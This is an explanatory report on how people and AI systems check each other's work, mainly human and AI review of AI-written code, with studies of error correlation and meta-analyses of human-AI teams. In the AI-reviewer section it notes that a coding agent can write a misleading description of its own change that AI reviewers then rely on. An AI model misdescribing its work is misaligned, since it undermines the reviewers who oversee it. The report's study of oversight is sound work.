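Such a design needs a danger that a machine can measure reliably and a short response that is almost always better than doing nothing. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. Emergency braking in cars comes close, though hard braking for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. A robotaxi waiting for a remote helper at a dark intersection has no equivalent of the pull-up, since both stopping and driving on can do harm. A doctor with an uncertain diagnosis has no equivalent either, because every treatment has risks and the right one depends on the diagnosis. In the German breast-screening study, the software could therefore only prompt radiologists to look again at images they had dismissed.

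## People reviewing code written by AI

A programmer can spend hours checking one piece of code, while a pilot may have only seconds to take over from automation. Code review is difficult because of volume, since AI can write code much faster than people can read it. The load on reviewers builds up over months, whereas requests overwhelmed the robotaxis' remote helpers in San Francisco within a few hours.

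Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues check before someone merges it into the shared program. When an AI writes the change and a person checks it, the two form a review pairing.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

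Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
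|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comment per reviewer roughly doubled. These approvals made up nearly all of the added human review. Some may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but careful readings and quick clicks look the same in the records.

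AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish at the peak in 2025. That figure later fell, but mainly because more changes merged without written human comments. Among changes that did receive them, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

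He and colleagues call their results an "upper envelope" because the company was an unusually favourable place for AI. It was young, set no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories. In the researchers' main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone at once, adopting AI raised the same developer's output by about 1.5 times. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance. A bank with twenty-year-old software should therefore expect less extra code. The "upper envelope" applies only to the gain in output, not to the harm from weaker review.

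### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers treat as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, also fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality stayed the same.

A high merge rate is weak evidence of reliable code once the checks before merging have become more lenient. The revert rate is better evidence, but a team can only revert a change after someone notices the bug, and people now read less of the code. Teams also fix many bugs with a new change instead of a revert. In a hypothetical example, a company merges 1,000 changes, of which 40 contain serious bugs. It reverts 20 and fixes the other 20 with new changes. A year later it merges 2,000 changes, of which 160 contain serious bugs. It reverts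 40, fixes 70 with new changes and hasn't yet found the other 50. The revert rate is 2% both times, although the share of changes with serious bugs has doubled from 4% to 8%.

At the real company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same analysis. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. They did find that developers opened more bug fixes after merging AI-written changes, but also more new features, by almost the same margin. This is mildly reassuring, though it covers only fixes by the same developer in the same repository within 14 days.

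*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 37,623 pull requests, most of them from five commercial coding agents, for 90 days after merging. On several measures, quality and later maintenance differed more between agents than between agents and people. Switching agents may therefore change the environment for a company's reviewers as much as starting to use AI does. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) reports that CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, counted 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human code across 470 pull requests. CodeRabbit benefits from that conclusion, and an "issue" can be trivial.

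Outages are harder to attribute to AI-written code. Amazon's retail website had several serious failures in one week of March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The article also says that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code and that no such approval rule existed. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon blamed an engineer's actions for the AI-related incident. The public record doesn't settle which account is right, so the outages are weak evidence about AI-written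 code.

### People miss what they rarely find

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may become worse at finding bugs as the AI improves, because bugs become rarer and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to this effect too.

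One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low "quitting threshold", which makes searches faster but leaves more of the image unexamined. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on wandering attention. Both could happen to someone reading a long code change.

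Fewer bugs can get through even when the reviewer misses a larger share of them. If an AI introduces bugs in 500 of 1,000 changes and the reviewer misses 7%, 35 bugs get through. With a better AI that introduces bugs in only 10, 3 get through even if the reviewer misses 30%. The company is therefore still better off with the better AI under ordinary conditions. But a change in the environment, such as a new version of a software library, could suddenly make that AI wrong in 100 of 1,000 changes. A reviewer who still searches as if bugs were rare would then miss 30% of them, or 30 bugs, at least until she notices that something has changed.

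These figures come from reading images, which is a different task from reading code. Still, image screening is closer to code review than the older vigilance experiments are, because signals in those experiments appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an image in a screening task stays on the screen until the expert chooses to move on. A pull request also stays available until the reviewer moves on.

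### Paying someone to look for rare failures

The second problem concerns motivation. Suppose that checking a change costs a reviewer effort worth c, that she earns a bonus b for each failure she catches, and that a change contains a failure with probability p. If she always finds the failure when she checks, she gains from checking only if:

pb ≥ c

If c is $2 and 1 in 20 changes fails, the bonus must be at least $40. If the AI improves until only 1 in 1,000 changes fails, the minimum bonus rises to $2,000.

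In its simplest form, the bonus still costs the company an average of $2 per change, because the company pays the $2,000 only once in 1,000 changes. But a reviewer who checks 50 changes a month would wait an average of 20 months for a bonus, and the company has to confirm that each reported failure is real.

Companies often pay for correct results instead, and then the average cost rises as well. Suppose the reviewer earns R whenever the final code turns out to be correct. Without checking, she still earns R with probability 1 − p, so checking adds only pR to her expected pay. She therefore needs R ≥ c/p, and the company pays it on every correct change. Assume that a failure would cost the company $100,000:

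| Failure probability | Value of a check to the company | Reviewer's effort | Pay needed per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $5,000 | $2 | $40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $2 | $2,000 |

In the second row, the check is worth fifty times the effort it takes, yet the company would lose money by paying enough to motivate someone to do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they conclude that a rational company may delay using advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

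*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any pay scheme based only on whether results are correct, the required pay grows without limit as p approaches zero. With a fixed payment per correct result, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For more complicated schemes, the proven lower bound grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

Few programmers receive a bonus per bug, but b can also stand for professional pride or the wish to avoid blame for an outage. Knowledge at Wharton asserts that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it gives no measurement. Evidence from the company with the doubled output doesn't settle whether norms are enough, because overload alone could explain the silent approvals there. Reviewers at that company also wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable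 ones, so they had not simply stopped caring.

### Reading fewer changes more carefully

If people can't read every change properly, a company can direct them to the riskiest ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug and that people have time to read 200. A random selection would include about 4 of the buggy changes. If a risk ranking puts 15 of them among the 200, the share of reviewed changes with a serious bug rises from 2% to 7.5%. This lowers the bonus needed in the simple model from $100 to about $27.

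The other 5 bugs ship in changes that nobody has read. The ranking is based on what was risky in the past, so after a shift, bugs may appear in changes that look routine. A team can guard against this by also reading a small random sample of the changes it would otherwise skip. If 5 in 800 of those changes have bugs, a team that samples 40 a week will read a buggy one about once a month. If the share of buggy changes rises to 5%, it will read about two a week. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to monitor which code people no longer read.

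### Planted errors

Another remedy is to plant errors on purpose. Yin and colleagues propose that an organisation make the AI's output wrong in a known share of cases, ρ, and pay a bonus to people who correct those cases. The reviewer can't tell which cases they are, so she checks all of them if:

ρb ≥ c

With errors planted in 1 of 20 cases and c = $2, a $40 bonus is enough no matter how accurate the AI becomes. The organisation knows where it planted the errors, so it can also measure how many its reviewers miss.

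Planted errors might also help reviewers stay attentive. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms, which in code review means extra work for the code's authors.

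The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Adding frequent targets of another kind was one of the remedies that failed. *How did I miss that?* describes an experiment in which people searched for specific targets and for any member of a broader category. When the category targets made up a fifth of all targets, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific ones. The category targets were inherently harder to find, but the gap disappeared when they were four times as common as the specific ones. A company that plants only misspelt variable names may train its reviewers to find those while they still miss security holes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected, but these won't include the new mistakes that follow a shift.

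The method of planting errors comes from data labelling, where a wrong label is easy to remove. A company that plants bugs in software needs a reliable way to keep them out of the released program, and its reviewers spend scarce time on changes it never intended to use.

### Limits on submissions and automated tests

A company can also limit submissions to what its reviewers can handle. In the company that He and colleagues studied, keeping the load per reviewer at its old level would have meant letting total volume grow to only 1.5 times its starting level, instead of 3.1 times. Because the number of active developers had also grown by about half, this limit would have cancelled almost the whole gain in output per developer, unless people had spent more of their time reviewing. Limiting the size of each change restricts output less and may help, because large changes tend to attract a smaller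 share of useful comments.

Automated tests reduce the effort of checking. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one, and it works as well on the thousandth change as on the first. If tests and clearer displays cut the cost of the reviewer's effort from $2 to 20 cents, the required bonus falls tenfold. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical model of checking time, predicts that making work easier to verify reduces both the errors that escape and the total time spent. It also predicts that improving the AI's accuracy alone mainly saves time, because people who know its error rate check less as it improves. This second prediction looks too pessimistic compared with the visual-search figures, where escaped errors fell from 35 to 3.

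Tests catch only failures that someone thought to test for. If the same AI misunderstands a requirement and then writes both the code and its tests, the incorrect code may pass because the tests contain the same misunderstanding.

### AI reviewers

The company in the 2026 study relied mostly on AI reviewers to keep up. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how good such reviewers are. They collected bugs that people had found and fixed, traced each one to the change that introduced it, and gave that change to an AI without saying it contained a bug. The AI succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified the bug.

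The best model caught 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure is more encouraging because the original reviewers had missed those bugs. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from one large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project to find. The AI reviewers also did worse on large and varied changes, which are hard for people too.

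The test gives little information about false alarms, and it can't include bugs that nobody has ever found. The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote many of them without AI. An AI reviewer may do worse on bugs introduced by a similar AI. Yang and colleagues also found cases in which the reviewer relied on a misleading description of the change, and a coding agent can write such a description itself.

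Human reviewers don't always do better with an AI reviewer's help. The same paper cites an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. An AI's comments can draw reviewers' attention to the parts of a change they cover and away from the rest.

### When models make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer is most useful when it fails on different code changes than the AI author and the other reviewers do. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 28% of bugs. If their errors are independent, about 8% of bugs get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses 80% of the bugs the first missed, about 22% get past both, so the second reviewer adds little.

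Researchers have measured such overlap outside code review:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong, and more of it between more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
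- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, two human reviewers 3.4%, and one of each 5.1%.

Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the overlap because they offer only a few wrong answers. The scientific reviews are closer to code review, but they measure shared criticisms rather than shared oversights. Still, they fit the image experiments, in which models' errors were more like each other's than like people's. A team that wants a second AI reviewer should therefore test both reviewers on known bugs and see which ones both miss.

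Shared errors matter more when many companies use the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies use unrelated models, and each has a 1% chance each month of merging a serious security hole that its reviewers miss. About 10 companies are affected in a typical month, and practically never more than 30. If they all use one model to write and review code, and it misunderstands how a common software library works, the same hole may enter all 1,000 programs. If there is a 1% chance of that happening each month, the average is still 10 companies a month, but every company is affected when it happens, and an attacker who finds the hole in one program can try it on the others. This is a common-cause failure, and a company that looks only at its own error rate can't detect the risk. The vendor can correct the model for everyone, but the holes already merged remain in each company's code until someone finds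 them.

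## What meta-analysis and theory say about any pairing

Code review, cancer screening and the other cases differ in task, technology and people, so none shows how an average human-AI pair performs. A meta-analysis can estimate that. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

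The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one side did better by half a standard deviation.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
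| Pair against the better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks of creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The pairs showed a loss in decision tasks and a gain in creative tasks. The difference between the two was significant, but the creative gain rests on only 34 results and could be zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

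In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the decision after receiving the AI's input. The averages therefore describe AI advice, and provide little evidence about deferral, independent judgement or machine safety nets.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that it matters so much which partner is stronger because people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that fits this explanation but doesn't test it. The experiment used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for several tasks. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

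### Short experiments in stable conditions

These averages are of little use for judging robustness. The researchers compared experiments by factors such as task, type of AI and type of participant, but not by whether conditions had changed since the AI's training. Most experiments of this kind test the AI on cases that resemble its training data, a practice Liu, Lai and Tan criticized in 2021.

The experiments were also short. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without being told the right answers. They had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong, let alone notice that it had started to make more errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*,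 a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that studies mostly measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

Ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answers. Compared with the better partner alone, the pairs averaged +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. Among experiments that explained the AI's predictions, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may help mainly when people can check whether it led to a right answer. Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative because none of the studies varied only the feedback.

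The comparison with the better partner also assumes that an organisation knows which partner that is. In the worked example, the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 65% after the shift, and the person's falls from 85% to 80%. If a pair scores 92% before the shift and 78% after it, a meta-analysis would record two losses, because the AI alone does better before the shift and the person alone does better after it. But an organisation that can't tell which conditions it is in has to choose one arrangement for all of them. The pair then has the highest average accuracy if shifted conditions hold between about 19% and 78% of the time. If they are rarer, the AI alone has the highest average, though it still scores 13 points less than the pair when they occur.

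### Experiments with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since automated their analysis and limited it to generative AI. Their October 2026 preprint, *AutoAnalysis*, reports that pairs scored 0.53 higher on average than people alone, based on 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of these results could also be compared with the AI alone, and in those the pairs scored 0.35 below the better partner.

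That is a larger loss than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so pairs may not have become worse. The newer figure does suggest that better models have not removed the problem. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain the gain.

AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, and a model from a different company checked another 30. The researchers warn that models from different families may still make similar errors, as models answering legal questions did. The average itself therefore came from a review pairing, and only larger independent checks can show how many errors remain.

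### A "no free lunch" theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that combining two opinions is risky even when both partners judge their own uncertainty perfectly. Poor experiments or distracted participants therefore can't be the whole reason pairs disappoint.

The theorem concerns yes/no questions. Let Y be 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. For a case x, partner i gives a probability Pᵢ(x) that the answer is yes. Each partner is calibrated, or in symbols:

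Pr[Y = 1 | Pᵢ(x) = p] = p

A partner working alone answers yes above 50% and no below it. A fixed rule C takes all the partners' probabilities and returns a yes or a no. Suppose the rule is never less accurate than the least accurate partner, in any possible setting:

accuracy of C ≥ min(accuracy of partner 1, ..., accuracy of partner n)

Then there must be one partner k whose answer the rule always follows:

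C(p₁, ..., pₙ) = pₖ rounded to 0 or 1

Every rule for combining partners' predictions that does more than follow one partner, including averaging and majority voting, will do worse than every partner in some settings. The only real exception is when a partner gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

A small example, built with the method from the proof, shows how this happens. Here the rule is to follow whichever partner is more confident:

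| Cases | Right answer | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 25% | 80% | Yes (wrong) |
| 1 | Yes | 25% | 100% | Yes |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | No | 80% | 25% | Yes (wrong) |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 25% | Yes |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% | Yes |

Both partners are calibrated. For instance, the person says 80% in 15 cases, and the answer is yes in 12 of them. Each partner alone gets 28 of the 32 cases right, but the rule and averaging the two probabilities each get only 26. When the AI says 80%, the answer is yes four times in five overall, but always no if the person also says 25%. Calibration describes each partner separately, so it doesn't show how their errors are related.

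### What a real pair can escape

One exception to the theorem is a pair in which one partner makes every decision and the other overrides it only when certain. Being 95% confident is not enough. The F-16's ground-collision system comes close to this arrangement because it acts when a crash is seconds away. The guarantee no longer holds if a program meets unfamiliar inputs and reports certainty when it is wrong, as it may.

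A pair can also avoid this problem if its members make independent errors, which is why a jury's majority can be more accurate than any one juror. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can generally ensure such independence between a person and an AI. Independence is least likely when the person sees the AI's answer before forming a judgment, as the nurses did.

The most practical way around this is to record both partners' answers alongside the right answer for each case. In the table, these records would show that the right answer is always no when one partner gives 25% and the other gives 80%. A rule that used this pattern would get all 32 cases right. Training a model to hand over cases relies on the same kind of data.

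But a shift can make these records wrong while both partners stay calibrated. Suppose there are 17 new cases. In 4 of them, the person says 25%, the AI says 80% and the answer is yes. In another 12, the person says 25% and the AI is certain the answer is no. In the last one, the AI says 80% and the person is certain the answer is no. If the certain answers are all correct, both partners are as well calibrated as before, yet the learned rule is now wrong every time the person says 25% and the AI says 80%. Checking each partner's calibration would not reveal the change, so somebody has to check their disagreements against correct answers from the new conditions.

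The theorem is also narrower than its name suggests. It proves that bad settings exist, but not that they are common. It counts all mistakes equally. Peng and colleagues note that if the score is instead the squared error of the probability, averaging never does worse than the worst partner. They leave open whether the theorem holds for questions with more than two answers. The rule in the theorem uses only the partners' probabilities, while a doctor can look at the patient again.

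### How shared errors limit the gain

A preprint from May 2026, with no sign of peer review, tries to say how much overlap in errors a pair can afford. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure overlap by the correlation ρ between the person's errors and the AI's. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then:

share of cases both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

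Suppose both partners are right 80% of the time, and that when they disagree, a rule picks the right one in three cases out of four. The formula then gives:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Both wrong | Disagree | Pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 6.4% | 81.6% |

A rule that chooses between the two answers can gain only where they disagree, so the gain over 80% shrinks from 8 points to 1.6 as the errors overlap more.

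Guo and colleagues go further and argue that above a threshold correlation, both partners are mostly guessing when they disagree, and no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better one. They tested this on 4,000 person-model pairs labelling noisy pictures. Pairs below the predicted threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which could be chance.

The threshold is too doubtful to justify an organisation's approving or rejecting a pairing. The preprint describes the threshold for two equally accurate partners as about equal to their accuracy, so 0.8 if each is right 80% of the time. But its formula reduces to a²/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy, and this gives 3.2, when no correlation can be higher than 1. The researchers say that the formula is exact only near 50% accuracy, and they leave the full derivations to an extended version. The link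 between shared errors and a smaller gain doesn't depend on the threshold, since it follows from the arithmetic above.

### Do two checkers multiply their reliability?

Adding a second checker may help less than it seems if both checkers miss the same problems. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to a laboratory-safety test that judged AI models unsafe partly because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. If a person finds 80% of hazards, an AI finds 70%, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3), so together they would find 94%. Under the same assumption, the AI would raise the total to 85% for a tired person on a night shift who finds only half of the hazards.

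Multiplying the two miss rates is right only if the misses are independent. The joint miss rate can range from zero, if the AI finds everything the person overlooks, to 20%, the person's own rate, if the AI overlooks all the same hazards. With a modest error correlation of 0.3, the formula above gives 11.5%, almost twice the 6% from multiplication. A change in the environment can raise the joint miss rate, for instance when a laboratory introduces a chemical whose dangers neither the person nor the AI recognizes.

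The calculation also assumes that the person still finds 80% of hazards when she works with the AI. Suppose she accepts every hazard on the AI's list but searches less carefully for others. If she finds half of what the AI missed, instead of 80%, the pair misses 15%. If she finds only a third, the pair misses 20%, the same as she would miss alone, and if she finds less than a third, she would do better without the AI.

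People change their answers when they see the AI's. Reverberi and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to judge 504 videos of bowel lesions with and without AI. The doctors moved towards the AI's opinion when it was right (odds ratio 3.48) and, less strongly, when it was wrong (1.85), where an odds ratio of 1 would mean no influence. They told right advice from wrong well enough that the pair beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone. Losing independence therefore makes the multiplied figure a poor forecast, but it does not always make a pair worse.

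Radpour acknowledges that over-reliance can correlate the person's errors with the AI's and wants tests to measure this, but presents no experiment. Radpour also treats false alarms as mere friction. If the person raises a false alarm in 5% of safe situations and the AI in 20%, and their alarms are independent, at least one of them raises a false alarm in 24%. Hospitals saw in 2020 that many extra alerts can burden a busy staff.

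### Pooling independent diagnoses

One way to prevent the AI from influencing people is to collect their answers separately and let software combine them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tried this with 2,133 written medical cases, 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It works in four steps:

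1. Each physician and each model lists possible diagnoses, the most likely first.
2. Software matches different names for the same illness.
3. Each diagnosis earns points equal to the source's weight divided by its place on the list. The weights come from how accurate physicians as a group, and each model, were on a separate part of the cases.
4. The software adds up the points and ranks the diagnoses.

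For example, suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. A model with a weight of 1.2 lists only the clot. Pneumonia gets 1 point, and the clot gets 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7.

Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than single physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. These gains are compatible with the losses in the meta-analysis, where a person usually had to decide how to use the AI's advice.

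Although the physicians and models had no contact, their errors were not independent. Physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of all cases, but in 62% to 70% of the cases a model had missed. For the best model, these figures imply that both missed the diagnosis about 24% of the time, compared with 17% if their misses had been independent. Some cases are hard for everyone, but a physician still named the right diagnosis in about a third of the cases a model had missed, so pooling their diagnoses could still help.

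The researchers set the weights on some cases and tested them on others from the same collection, so they did not test the weights under shift. If a new disease made the models much less accurate, the old weights would still give the models as much influence as before. Pooling also requires people to diagnose every case, including those the AI would have got right.

### Switching between two models

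In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) keep the usual pairing, in which an AI advises a person, but change the AI. They start from evidence that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. People may then ignore the AI when they are unsure and need it.

A single model can't fully serve both purposes, so the team trained two. One imitates people's judgements in cases where people are confident. The other learns the right answers in cases where they are not. For each new case, the software shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. The team tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse:

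| AI that gives the advice | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One model trained for the pair's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People alone were right 65.1% of the time. Switching gave the best pair, but that pair was 7.5 points worse than the switching AI alone, which is a loss by the meta-analysis's standard. The people in the test were simulated from earlier answers, and they trusted the AI according to a formula the team chose. The team also stopped training the models early so that people would have something to contribute.

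The main experiments include no environment shift, and the design could do badly in one. In Amin and colleagues' formula, a person's trust depends on how often the AI agrees with her when she is confident, even if both are wrong. Suppose the first model agrees with her in 90% of those cases, so she accepts the second model's advice 90% of the time when she is unsure. She would get 60% of the unsure cases right alone. The second model gets 80% right, so the pair gets 78%. If a shift lowers the second model's accuracy to 50%, the pair gets 51% right, nine points less than she would alone. Her trust doesn't fall, because the first model still agrees with her as often as before when she is confident.
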